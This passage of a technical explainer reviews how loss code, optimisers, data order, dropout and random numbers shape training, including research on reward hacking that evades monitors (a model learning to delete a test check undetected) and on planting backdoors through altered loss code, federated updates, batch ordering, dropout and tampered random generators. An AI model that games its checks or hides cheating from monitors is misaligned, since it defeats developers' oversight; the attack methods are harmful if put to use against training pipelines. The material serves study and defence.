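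A developer who penalises bad reasoning can thus lose a way of finding bad behaviour. In September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI published guidelines for training with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders and tuning the graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. Graders would then judge what a model does, and developers could still check its reasoning separately, because the reward would not have shaped it.

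OpenAI has not always followed this recommendation itself. It disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that some of its training had graded the chain of thought by mistake. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, the graders, language models whose scores feed into the reward, had access to the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning of recent OpenAI models. The evidence made OpenAI less worried about these incidents, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. But OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and it kept its policy of avoiding such pressure.

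Keeping the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully solve the problem. A grader that sees only a model's actions still makes mistakes, which the model can learn to exploit. The reasoning could also become less informative for other reasons, for instance if training for shorter answers discouraged the model from writing out its plans. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now evaluates, during training and again before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

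Hu, Ward and colleagues tested a way of using a monitor without penalising the behaviour it detects. Their method, GRAFT, confines the parameter changes from flagged attempts to a separate set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. In the worked example, $v$ absorbed the error from a wrong label and left $w$ at 2. GRAFT does this on purpose and then deletes the equivalent of $v$. It also prevented some cheating that the monitors had missed. The separate weights may have already learned to produce similar behaviour, so the main weights had less to learn from the unflagged cases. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, so they don't show how the method would work on a frontier model trained for much longer.

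### Backdoors through the loss code

In all these cases, the person who chooses the loss also wants the model to work. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, examined an attacker who alters the code that calculates the loss and touches nothing else. The altered code adds a second loss to the one the victim intended:

$$\ell = \alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{main}} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{second}}$$

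The first term measures errors on the victim's task and the second measures errors on the attacker's task, such as giving a chosen label to every picture that contains the trigger. The weights $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are positive and add up to 1.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model. The attacker doesn't need this access because the victim's program passes the model, a batch of inputs and their labels to the loss code at every step. The loss code makes altered copies of some inputs, relabels them according to a fixed rule and calculates the second loss on them. It then returns a single number, which the victim's unmodified optimiser lowers as usual. The stored dataset doesn't change, so inspecting it wouldn't reveal the attack. The attacker does need to know the task, the general kind of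 data and the likely architectures.

The hard part for the attacker is setting the two weights. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the model never learns the second task, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at the first, which the owner would notice. An attacker who controlled the whole process could try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker cannot, so the code calculates the weights during training with a method from research on teaching one model several tasks at once. This method compares the gradients of the two losses and balances them.

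Automatic weights worked somewhat better than fixed weights. In a test with two extra tasks, the model's accuracy on its main task was 96.0% with automatic weights and 94.5% with equal fixed weights, compared with 95.8% for a model without the attack. The bigger advantage is that the attacker has nothing to tune.

The main experiments used ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes, and ResNet18, a common image classifier. The second task was to label any picture with the trigger as a hen.

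| Training and trigger | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, without and with the attack | Pictures with the trigger given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, small pattern | 65.3%, 65.3% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning, small pattern | 69.1%, 69.1% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning, single pixel | 69.1%, 68.9% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning, physical object in the scene | 69.1%, 68.7% | 99% |

Without the attack, models gave the attacker's label to about 0% of these pictures. The largest drop in ordinary accuracy was 0.4 points, which is too small for a developer to recognise as a sign of tampering.

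The second task can be more complicated than assigning a wrong label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered the training of a model that counts the faces in a photograph, so that a trigger made it identify four particular people instead. It identified them with 62% accuracy, and its counting accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%. In another test, a model that rated film reviews learned to rate as positive any review that mentioned a particular name. That backdoor works on reviews written by people with no connection to the attacker, because the name is already in the text.

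The attack slows training. An ordinary step makes one forward pass through the model on a batch and one backward pass to get the gradient. Each batch that the attack affects needs one more forward pass and two more backward passes, five in total, although the attack doesn't have to affect every batch. A developer could detect the attack from the slowdown, but only if they knew how long the same run should take on the same machines. Training time varies with the hardware and the batch size, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noted that such baselines didn't exist for many popular frameworks. They also reported that the attack could defeat the backdoor detectors of the time.

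They found that ordinary software tests would have been little help. The tests in three of the most popular code libraries for PyTorch, fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, checked only that the loss had the right dimensions, so code that returned the wrong number would have passed. This was in 2020, and the libraries may have added tests since. In the worked example, a test of the value would check that the loss at $w = 0$ is 18.67. Such tests are harder to write for large models because results vary slightly between machines.

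The fairseq and fast.ai libraries kept the loss code in separate modules, while transformers calculated the loss inside each model's own code. In the transformers design, a person who supplies a model's code can also supply its loss, and a developer who has carefully checked the main training script may never have read the loss code.

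## What does the optimiser decide that the loss leaves open?

When many parameter settings tie for the lowest loss, as they do in large networks, the optimiser and the initialisation determine which of them training reaches. A model with two weights and one training example is enough to show this:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad x = (1, 2), \quad y = 5$$

The loss $(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2$ is zero wherever $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, so every point on that line fits the data perfectly.

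If gradient descent starts from (0, 0), the first gradient is (−10, −20), and every later one is also a multiple of (1, 2), because the second input is twice the first. The weights therefore move in the direction (1, 2) until they reach the line at (1, 2), the point on the line closest to the start.

Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, keeps two running averages for each parameter: $m_i$, of the gradient, and $v_i$, of the squared gradient. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, its update is

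$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \epsilon\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{v_i}$ cancels the size of the gradient. The gradient for $w_2$ is always twice the gradient for $w_1$, but its $\sqrt{v_i}$ is also twice as large, so both weights move equally far at every step. They reach the line at (5/3, 5/3).

An optimiser can also fall between gradient descent and Adam. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a version that divides by $v_i^{\,p}$, where $p = 0$ is close to plain gradient descent and $p = 1/2$ is close to Adam. The table shows what each method predicts for the new input (1, 0).

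| Method | Start | End | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Halfway, $p = 1/4$ | (0, 0) | (1.31, 1.85) | 1.31 |
| Adam | (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent | (4, 0) | (4.2, 0.4) | 4.2 |
| Either | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 |

In the last row the loss is zero at the start, so the gradient is zero and the weights never move. Anyone who supplies the initial weights can therefore influence the result. In larger problems, the order of the data can also influence it.

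An implicit bias is a preference that comes from the training procedure rather than from any term in the loss. Gradient descent started from zero ends at the same point that a vanishingly small penalty on squared weights would select. Adam ends at the point on the line whose larger weight is as small as possible. A tiny penalty on the absolute values of the weights would select a third point, (0, 2.5).

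### Equal error, different functions

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues formalised the problem as underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can return many models with about the same error on held-out data, so a developer can't tell from that error which one they have.

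Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, tested how much of this variation comes from the optimiser. They trained four kinds of network with SGD, Adam and Muon to predict how much the share prices of S&P 500 companies would swing the next day. They trained each of the twelve combinations thirteen times and tested them on 564,795 held-out observations. For 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations, a statistical test found no difference in average error, though that doesn't prove the errors were equal. Only 10 pairs passed a test for equality to within 0.003, and 45 passed to within 0.010, on a scale where most of the networks scored about 0.58.

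They then gave the optimisers identical starting weights and identical batches. In eleven of twelve comparisons, predictions from different optimisers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than predictions from repeated runs of either one. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the size of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

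Such differences can matter to people who use the forecasts. Two networks' forecasts produced nearly the same return relative to risk (0.420 and 0.411), but following them would have required an investor to trade 16.3% and 10.5% of the portfolio each day, respectively. This comparison includes data on which the models had trained, so it is weaker evidence than the held-out tests. Cortesi and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and the penalty on weights separately for each combination, so they compared whole configurations and not just update rules.

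Share prices are also a favourable case for the argument, because the data are so noisy that they rule out few models. In vision and language, different optimisers often produce clearly different test errors, so a developer can choose the better one. The average test error can still hide a trade-off, however. When Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a larger $p$ lowered the loss on most pictures but could raise it on the worst ones.

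The learning rate also restricts where training can end. In the earlier one-weight example, the gradient was $\frac{28}{3}(w-2)$, so the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, was about 9.33. Gradient descent settles at a minimum only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature, here 0.21, which is why a learning rate of 0.25 made the loss grow without limit. In a network with many minima, a large learning rate can therefore keep training out of the sharply curved ones. Cortesi and colleagues found signs of this when they cut the learning rate tenfold in a simple network that had been training with SGD. The largest curvature rose from about 29 to 85 and the loss kept falling, so the run had not reached a minimum before the cut, and the higher learning rate had been limiting its progress.

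### Choosing an optimiser for the solutions it finds

If the optimiser affects which solution training finds, designers could build optimisers to find solutions with properties they want. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue for this in their 2025 position paper, *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. They think the field judges optimisers too much by speed, a habit taken from problems with a single best solution, where an optimiser can change only how quickly it is found.

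Pascanu and colleagues' first example is forgetting. A network that learns one task and then another usually gets worse at the first. Plain gradient descent calculates each weight's change as if the others were fixed, so it tends to overshoot and then correct itself, which they think disturbs what the network has already learned. Adam has the same limitation because it rescales each weight's update separately. The optimiser Shampoo also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others.

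In one experiment, small networks learned three versions of a handwritten-digit dataset one after another, each with its pixels rearranged differently. From identical starting weights, the networks trained with Shampoo forgot less than those trained with SGD or AdamW. The Shampoo networks' internal activity also varied in fewer independent directions, which fits the idea that each task used less of the network. In a second test, a network learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Shampoo it kept some accuracy on the earlier pairs, but with Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate did not help.

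The second example is sparsity, where most weights are so close to zero that a developer can delete them. Pascanu and colleagues reinterpret an existing method as gradient descent that multiplies each weight's update by a power of the weight's own size. Small weights barely move, so training relies on the large ones. If the two-weight model starts at (1, 0.1), plain gradient descent ends at (1.76, 1.62). Multiplying each update by the weight's size, with small steps, ends at about (3.09, 0.95). The method trains more slowly and needs careful tuning, but designers may accept those drawbacks to get a model they can shrink.

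The experiments are tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues present them as thought experiments. They raise the objection that a designer could get the same result by rewriting the model, which is how the sparsity method originally worked. They reply that one route may be easier than the other, and that someone who fine-tunes a large pretrained model usually can't change its architecture but can still choose the optimiser.

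### What the data and the architecture can settle

The optimiser affects which solution training finds only when the data and the architecture allow more than one. Adding the pair $x = (1, 0)$, $y = 3$ to the two-weight example leaves a single solution, (3, 1), which both gradient descent and Adam reach from any start if the steps are small enough. The architecture can also limit training to one solution. If the designer forces the two weights to be equal in the original example, so that $f(x) = w(x_1 + x_2)$, the only solution is $w = 5/3$, whichever optimiser is used.

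Some of the evidence on real networks points the same way. In the share-price study, a linear formula with hand-built weekly, monthly and quarterly averages had a lower error than any of the networks, so a well-chosen design improved accuracy more than any change of optimiser did. The text that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining also affected their models' choices far more than the optimisers in these studies affected predictions, although the measures are not comparable.

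*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) compares architecture and optimiser settings on one task. One-layer transformers were trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Such networks often memorise the training examples and learn the general rule only much later, which researchers call grokking. Moving layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network, greatly changed the delay. The network learned the rule soonest when layer normalisation was in front of the part that processes each position separately. When it was only on the inputs that decide which positions to attend to, the network hadn't learned the rule after 10,000 epochs.

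Higher learning rates and stronger weight penalties also shortened the delay. The networks that Singh and colleagues compared in most detail all reached the same kind of solution, which represents numbers as positions in repeating waves. In this task, the architecture and the optimiser mostly changed how long the network took to reach that solution, but a developer who stopped training early would get a network that had only memorised the training data.

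Zhang and colleagues tried to separate differences in training speed from lasting differences by comparing runs at the same training loss instead of after the same number of steps. The effect of the learning rate mostly disappeared, but $p$ still affected how the updates were divided among the weights. The learning-rate finding fits the two-weight example, where any learning rate small enough to converge takes gradient descent from (0, 0) to the same point. It fits the sharp-curvature result less well, because there the learning rate limited which solutions training could reach.

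### Restricting which weights an example can change

Designers can also intervene in the update by deciding which weights each example may change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that multiplies the gradient by a mask chosen for each example. The data and the loss stay the same, but selected examples update only a chosen part of the network. Developers can then delete that part, which removes most of what the network learned from those examples.

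The wrong label from the earlier example shows why routing might work better than filtering. The pairs are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and the 9 should be a 6. Suppose the data contains two copies of the wrong pair and the developer notices only one. If the developer removes that copy, the other remains and the best $w$ is still 2.64. With routing, the developer instead splits the weight in two, $f(x) = (w + u)x$. The flagged copy updates only $u$, the two clean pairs train with $u$ switched off, and the unnoticed copy updates both. Training ends at $w = 2$ and $u = 1$, where the unnoticed copy already fits and has no gradient, so it doesn't change $w$. Deleting $u$ then leaves a model that doubles its input, as it should.

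Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The toy version is simpler than any real case because the developer knows for certain that two of the pairs are clean, and because no other example uses $u$.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and measured how well absorption works. They set aside a small share of the units in each layer for the unwanted material. Text confidently labelled as unwanted updates only those units. The model trains on a sample of ordinary text with those units switched off, and trains normally on everything else. In one test, they trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the model knew as much Spanish as a normal model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of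 that amount. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If the trend held at larger sizes, it would help developers with the problem Souly and colleagues identified, that a roughly fixed number of bad documents can affect a model of any size.

The second test used Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject and labels from Wikipedia's own imperfect classifier. At any level of general knowledge, the routed model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered text. Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology, to measure how much biology text it needed to match a model trained on unfiltered text.

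| Method | Biology text needed to relearn the subject |
|---|---|
| RMU, which alters a finished model to remove knowledge | 13 million tokens |
| Removing biology articles | 85 million |
| Also removing medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million |

With routing, the model needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability. The Wikipedia model had only 254 million parameters, too few for meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge, so the evidence consists of differences in loss. Like filtering, routing probably doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt.

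GRAFT applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by confining updates from flagged attempts at cheating to weights that the developer later deletes. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) report larger tests in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, including one on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles by filling in a short program, and it got the reward if its program passed a test that it could also rewrite. The monitor caught only one of the three ways to cheat, which was replacing the test with one that always passes. The model could also delete the check that each number appears once, or swap in an easier puzzle.

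When the monitor's flags lowered the reward, the model stopped replacing the test and learned to delete the check in about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the full model still cheated in up to 38% of attempts, but the rate fell almost to zero after Ward and colleagues deleted the separate weights. The remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model in a version of the task where cheating was impossible. With the same separate weights but no routing, it cheated about 22% of the time.

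GRAFT ignores flagged attempts when updating the main weights and doubles their effect on the separate ones. The Adam optimiser would have cancelled much of this difference in scale by dividing by the gradient's recent size, so Ward and colleagues changed it to calculate that size from the gradient before routing.

They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding work, half of which contained cheating, with a fifth of the cheating examples labelled. When told explicitly to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Each result comes from a single run, though, and most methods had similarly low cheating rates without the instruction. Ward and colleagues note that a developer may not want a model that ignores such an instruction.

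It is unclear how much of this success comes from absorption. A simpler explanation for the arithmetic test is that the full model was already earning the reward by replacing the test, so there was little pressure on it to learn the other tricks. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the Spanish units, which supports absorption, but Ward and colleagues did not see a strong separation of that kind in exploratory experiments.

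GRAFT can fail if the full model ends up only cheating, because it then produces no honest work to learn from. GRAFT also trains part of the time with the separate weights switched off, ideally on tasks where cheating is impossible. Without this extra training, performance fell almost to zero in two of six small test environments. Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties were known to backfire, so the results don't show how often penalties backfire in practice.

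### Updates and settings that affect backdoors

Attackers can also manipulate the update. In federated learning, participants called clients each train the shared model on their own data and send the resulting weight changes to a server, which averages them. A malicious client therefore controls its update as well as its data. In an attack called model replacement, it enlarges its update enough to turn the average into the attacker's model in a single step. The server can limit this by capping the size of each update. The alleged sabotage at ByteDance also altered updates, but it made training fail rather than planting hidden behaviour.

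Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, found that the honest clients' settings strongly affect such attacks. Their simplest calculation supposes that honest and malicious updates point in opposite directions. If a share $\alpha$ of clients is malicious and their learning rate is $\beta$ times the honest one, the attackers win when

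$$\alpha\beta > 1 - \alpha$$

With 10% malicious clients, they need more than nine times the honest learning rate. In practice the updates conflict only in part.

In Lachnit and Karame's main experiments, 100 clients trained an image classifier, 10 of them malicious. The attack lasted 200 rounds, and honest training continued for another 4,000. A backdoor's lifespan was the number of rounds after the attack for which it still worked on more than half of triggered pictures. The table shows the effect of raising the honest learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 for four published attacks.

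| Attack | Fall in the highest backdoor accuracy | Fall in lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 4 points | 87% |
| Chameleon | 52 points | 100% |
| DarkFed | 41 points | 97% |
| FCBA | 32 points | 100% |

Too high a learning rate harms the main task, but a rate of 0.2 gave about the same ordinary accuracy as 0.05 and made the model much harder to backdoor. Lachnit and Karame also show that some attacks have looked stronger than they are. The original test of A3FL sharply cut the honest clients' learning rate just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept that rate constant, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, though ordinary accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

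This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that a higher learning rate reduced the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed, because their fine-tuning runs applied one learning rate to clean and poisoned examples alike. In the federated case, raising the honest clients' learning rate enlarges only their updates, which then outweigh the attacker's and overwrite the backdoor faster.

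Batch size can matter as much. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models that write short descriptions of code, on 10,000 examples each. When 10 examples (0.1%) were poisoned, the average attack success rate was above 80% with a batch size of 1 and below 5% with a batch size of 32.

They explain that a poisoned example in a batch of one determines the whole step, while in a larger batch clean examples dilute it. Take the earlier trigger example, $f(x, c) = wx + vc$, trained with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.05, and suppose the clean pairs hold $w$ at 2. After ten passes over one poisoned pair, $v$ has moved from 0 to −7.8 with a batch of one, but only to −0.37 with a batch of 32. In both cases it is moving towards −12. Adam would cancel much of this difference for a weight like $v$, which only poisoned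 examples change, because it rescales each weight's step.

Larger batches also mean fewer training steps, so some of the apparent protection may be undertraining. The quality of the descriptions fell as batches grew. With batches of 32, one model scored 2.7 on a standard measure of overlap with human-written descriptions, compared with 18.3 after clean training with a batch of one. A model that performs this badly is not a good test of a defence. The other two models kept scores above 17, down from about 19, so undertraining is a less convincing explanation for them.

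## Can data order or random numbers alone change what is learned?

The order of the examples can change the result of training even when everything else stays the same. Suppose there are two examples, with the losses $\frac{1}{2}(w-2)^2$ and $\frac{1}{2}(w+2)^2$, whose sum is lowest at $w = 0$. Training starts at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5 and uses one example per step. If the first example comes first, $w$ moves to 1 and then to −0.5. In the opposite order, it moves to −1 and then to 0.5. Repeating the same order in every epoch doesn't remove the difference, because the value of $w$ at the end of each epoch approaches about −0.67 in the first order and 0.67 in the second.

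Order matters here because the two training examples disagree. In the earlier example, $w = 2$ fitted all three pairs, so the order affected only the path to that value. With a learning rate of $\epsilon$, the two orders end at $-2\epsilon^2$ and $2\epsilon^2$, so the results differ by only 0.01 when $\epsilon = 0.05$.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, were the first to describe an attack that changes only how training data reach the model. They start from an approximation of one epoch of SGD over $N$ batches, where $L_j$ is the loss on batch $j$ and $\theta_1$ is the starting point:

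$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \epsilon\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \epsilon^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

The first sum is the same in any order. The second multiplies the curvature of each batch's loss by the gradients of the batches before it, so it changes with the order. In the example with two losses, the first sum is zero and the last term is $0.25 \times (-2) = -0.5$ for one order and 0.5 for the other. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which also depend on the order.

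### Reordering and reshuffling

The attacker controls something between the stored data and the model, such as the storage system or the software that picks the batches. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker can't see the model and knows nothing about the data in advance. During the first epoch, the attacker passes the data on unchanged while copying it and training a small substitute model on it. From the second epoch on, the attacker sorts the data by the substitute's loss, for example from lowest to highest.

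Reordering changes the sequence of batches but not their contents. Reshuffling moves examples between batches, so one batch may hold only easy examples and another only hard ones. The formula suggests that reshuffling should do more damage. Random batches have similar gradients because each gradient is an average over a mixture of examples, while sorted batches can have very different ones.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 (a similar set of pictures with 10 classes) and AGNews (news articles labeled by topic). The table gives test accuracy for four ways of sorting the data.

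| Dataset | Random order | Batches reordered | Examples reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

Reordering had almost no effect on AGNews. In another test, the attack reordered a CIFAR-10 model's training data only during the tenth epoch, and training then returned to random order. With the most damaging order, in which every batch held a single class, the model had still not fully recovered 90 epochs later.

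### How much depends on the set-up

The table of reshuffling results reports each model's best epoch, which according to the caption was always the first, before the attack began. So the 26–31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is what a model learned from one ordinary epoch, and the attack then pushed accuracy down to roughly the 10% expected from guessing. The caption is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-100 results, where training accuracy is above 96%, far too high for a first epoch.

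The evidence that reordering batches lowers accuracy is weaker than it looks. In the main tests, the attacker replayed the batches from the first epoch, which also froze the random crops and rotations that normally vary each picture. When Shumailov and colleagues redrew the batches every epoch and then reordered them, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 89.4% to 90.3%, almost the same as with random order. The models trained on frozen batches also had higher training accuracy than the normal model (over 99%, compared with 95.5%), a common sign of memorisation. Much of the fall to 78–80% may therefore come from repeating identical pictures rather than from their order. The results table doesn't include a run with frozen batches in random order, which would settle this. Reshuffling still cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 11% and 35% when the data were redrawn.

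The settings may also have favoured the attacker. The table lists Adam with a learning rate of 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which is 100 times a common choice. The model still reached 90.5% in random order, so the rate didn't prevent learning, but the part of the update that depends on order grows with the learning rate. When Shumailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to sorted points, a tenfold higher rate made the parameters swing much more widely around the right answer, and using batches of four instead of one damped the swings. After trying many settings for the image models, they concluded that the attack works if the substitute model learns, doesn't converge immediately and has a high enough learning rate. The accuracy figures come from single runs, and Shumailov and colleagues put the usual variation at 1 to 3 points for images and up to 15 for text.

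Nobody seems to have published a replication on a large model. The closest evidence comes from *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026), which aimed to improve training, not harm it. Elgaar and Amiri trained language models on the same 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by word frequency, by the variety of verbs, or by the age at which people usually learn the words. In models with 14 million to 70 million parameters, random order gave noisier gradients than sorted text, but the differences were smaller at 410 million. Reversing one of the sorted orders lost much of its gain in accuracy. Sorting also changed which sources, such as code or web pages, the model saw early and late, so the effect may not come from difficulty alone.

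These results suggest that order matters less in larger models, but they don't rule out an attack, because they come from fixed orders and an attacker could adjust the order in response to how the model is doing. A bigger obstacle is that developers usually pretrain language models in a single pass, so an attacker who spends the first epoch copying the data would have no second epoch to attack. Someone who already had the dataset could still sort it, or hold back part of it and release it in a chosen order.

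Testing many orders on a large model would take a full training run for each. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by approximating Adam's updates with a similar expansion and using it to estimate the final parameters for any order. Most poisoning research leaves order out. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, assumes that the attacker can't choose when the model sees the poisoned documents and inserts them at random positions. That is realistic for an attacker who publishes web pages, but not for one who controls the storage system.

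### Backdoors from unaltered pictures

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors without adding or altering a picture. The optimiser uses only the sum of a batch's gradients, and different batches can have nearly the same sum. The attacker works out the gradient that a batch of pictures with the trigger and the wrong label would produce. The attacker then draws random batches of ordinary pictures and gives the model the batch whose gradient is closest to it.

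| Training data, CIFAR-10 | Pictures with the trigger given the attacker's label |
|---|---|
| Ordinary batches | about 10%, the same as guessing |
| Chosen batches, attacker can't see the model | 68% (±19) |
| Chosen batches, attacker can see the model | 91% (±13) |
| Pictures with the trigger and wrong labels | 99% |

The 91% and 68% are each the best result from three batch sizes. At the batch size that gave 91%, an attacker who couldn't see the model reached only 56%. The ranges show how much success varied with the label the attacker chose. These results are for a trigger that covered the whole picture. When the trigger covered only the top, success was 22% to 34% with access to the model and 16% to 18% without. This attack changes more than the order, because the attacker can also repeat some pictures and leave others out.

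The method needs ordinary examples whose gradients can approximate the poisoned example's gradient. In the earlier model with a trigger input, clean pairs never change the trigger's weight $v$, so no choice or order of them can teach that model the backdoor. Shumailov and colleagues note that the attack is impossible in general unless the gradients of ordinary data vary in every direction. Pictures meet this condition better than the earlier model's clean pairs because all their pixels vary.

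### Choosing what dropout switches off

Dropout usually switches off a random half of the signals that reach it. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) let an attacker choose which ones. The attacker couldn't change how many were switched off or alter the remaining values, so each step looked like normal dropout to anyone who checked only those two things.

The choice needs to be a clever one. When Yuan and colleagues always switched off the first half of each batch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 82.8% to 79.4%, and the loss was quickly recoverable. Three better choices gave these results on CIFAR-100, where normal training reached 60.9% accuracy:

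| What the attacker switches off | Overall accuracy | Effect on the target class |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest signals | 1.0% | No particular target |
| All signals from pictures of one class | 59.7% | The model never recognises it (80.2% before) |
| Signals chosen so that a few neurons see only a handful of pictures, all from one class | 61.2% | 47.1% of the pictures it assigns to the class belong there (81.7% before) |

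The last two attacks could pass a test that measures only overall accuracy. Losing one class in a hundred lowers accuracy by about one point, while the same attack on CIFAR-10 lowered it by about eight. The last row compares the best of five attacked runs with the average of five normal runs. Yuan and colleagues argue that an attacker can also repeat the training and keep the best model. A cloud provider could do this, but someone who hides bad dropout code in a software library and never sees the result could not.

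All of these attacks depend on information about the training data, so the attacker needs to replace the dropout code, and tampering with the source of random numbers wouldn't be enough. The first attack uses the strength of the signals, and the other two use the labels. Yuan and colleagues also built a version of the third that guesses the classes by grouping similar signals, so it can't choose its target. Lower dropout rates weaken the first attack because the attacker has fewer signals to switch off. Many developers of large language models now leave dropout out of pretraining, which removes this route.

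### False robustness certificates

An attacker who controls only the random numbers can still mislead the model's owner about how safe the model is. Randomised smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input can't change a classifier's answer. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, takes the most common answer, and calculates a radius $R$ within which no change to the input can alter that answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common answer has a probability of at least $p$, then

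$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a $p$ of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and a $p$ of 0.99 gives 0.58. The proof assumes that the noise follows the bell curve. If someone changes its shape so that the copies agree more often, the certificate promises too much.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered a few bits in the output of a widely used random number generator. In tests on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, their strongest attack skewed the noise and overstated the radius by more than half for 28% of the pictures on which the normal and attacked classifiers agreed. For one picture the radius was 81 times too large. In earlier research on another picture dataset, searches up to 1.5 times the true radius found an altered input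 that fooled the classifier 17% of the time, and searches up to twice the true radius found one 53% of the time. An attacker could also make the radius too small, so that the owner wastes computing time on extra checks.

NIST's standard tests for random number generators rejected the version that gave the factor of 81 in every trial on sequences of a million bits, and so did a test of whether the noise follows the bell curve. That version therefore doesn't fit Dahiya and colleagues' description of such attacks as extremely hard to detect. NIST's tests detected weaker versions reliably only on sequences longer than about 100,000 bits, although three of the tests that worked best have a recommended minimum of 100. The bell-curve test missed only the weakest version of one attack, which still overstated the radius by more than half for 7% of pictures.

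Dahiya and colleagues cite a precedent for tampering with a random number generator. The US National Security Agency promoted a generator as a standard for encryption, and the security company RSA used it by default. Documents leaked in 2013 confirmed that the agency had been working to weaken encryption standards.

### Randomness in machine learning frameworks

Ordinary training uses random numbers in many other places. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, surveyed these uses and what an attacker might gain from each. This is a shortened version of their table:

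| Use of random numbers | What an attacker might want |
|---|---|
| Splitting data into training and test sets | Unbalanced classes, lower accuracy |
| Choosing batches | Bad batches, unfair results |
| Random changes to training pictures, such as crops | Wrong answers on chosen inputs, with normal accuracy elsewhere |
| Starting weights | Slower training or lower accuracy |
| Dropout | A model that ignores certain classes |
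| Noise for randomised smoothing | False robustness figures |
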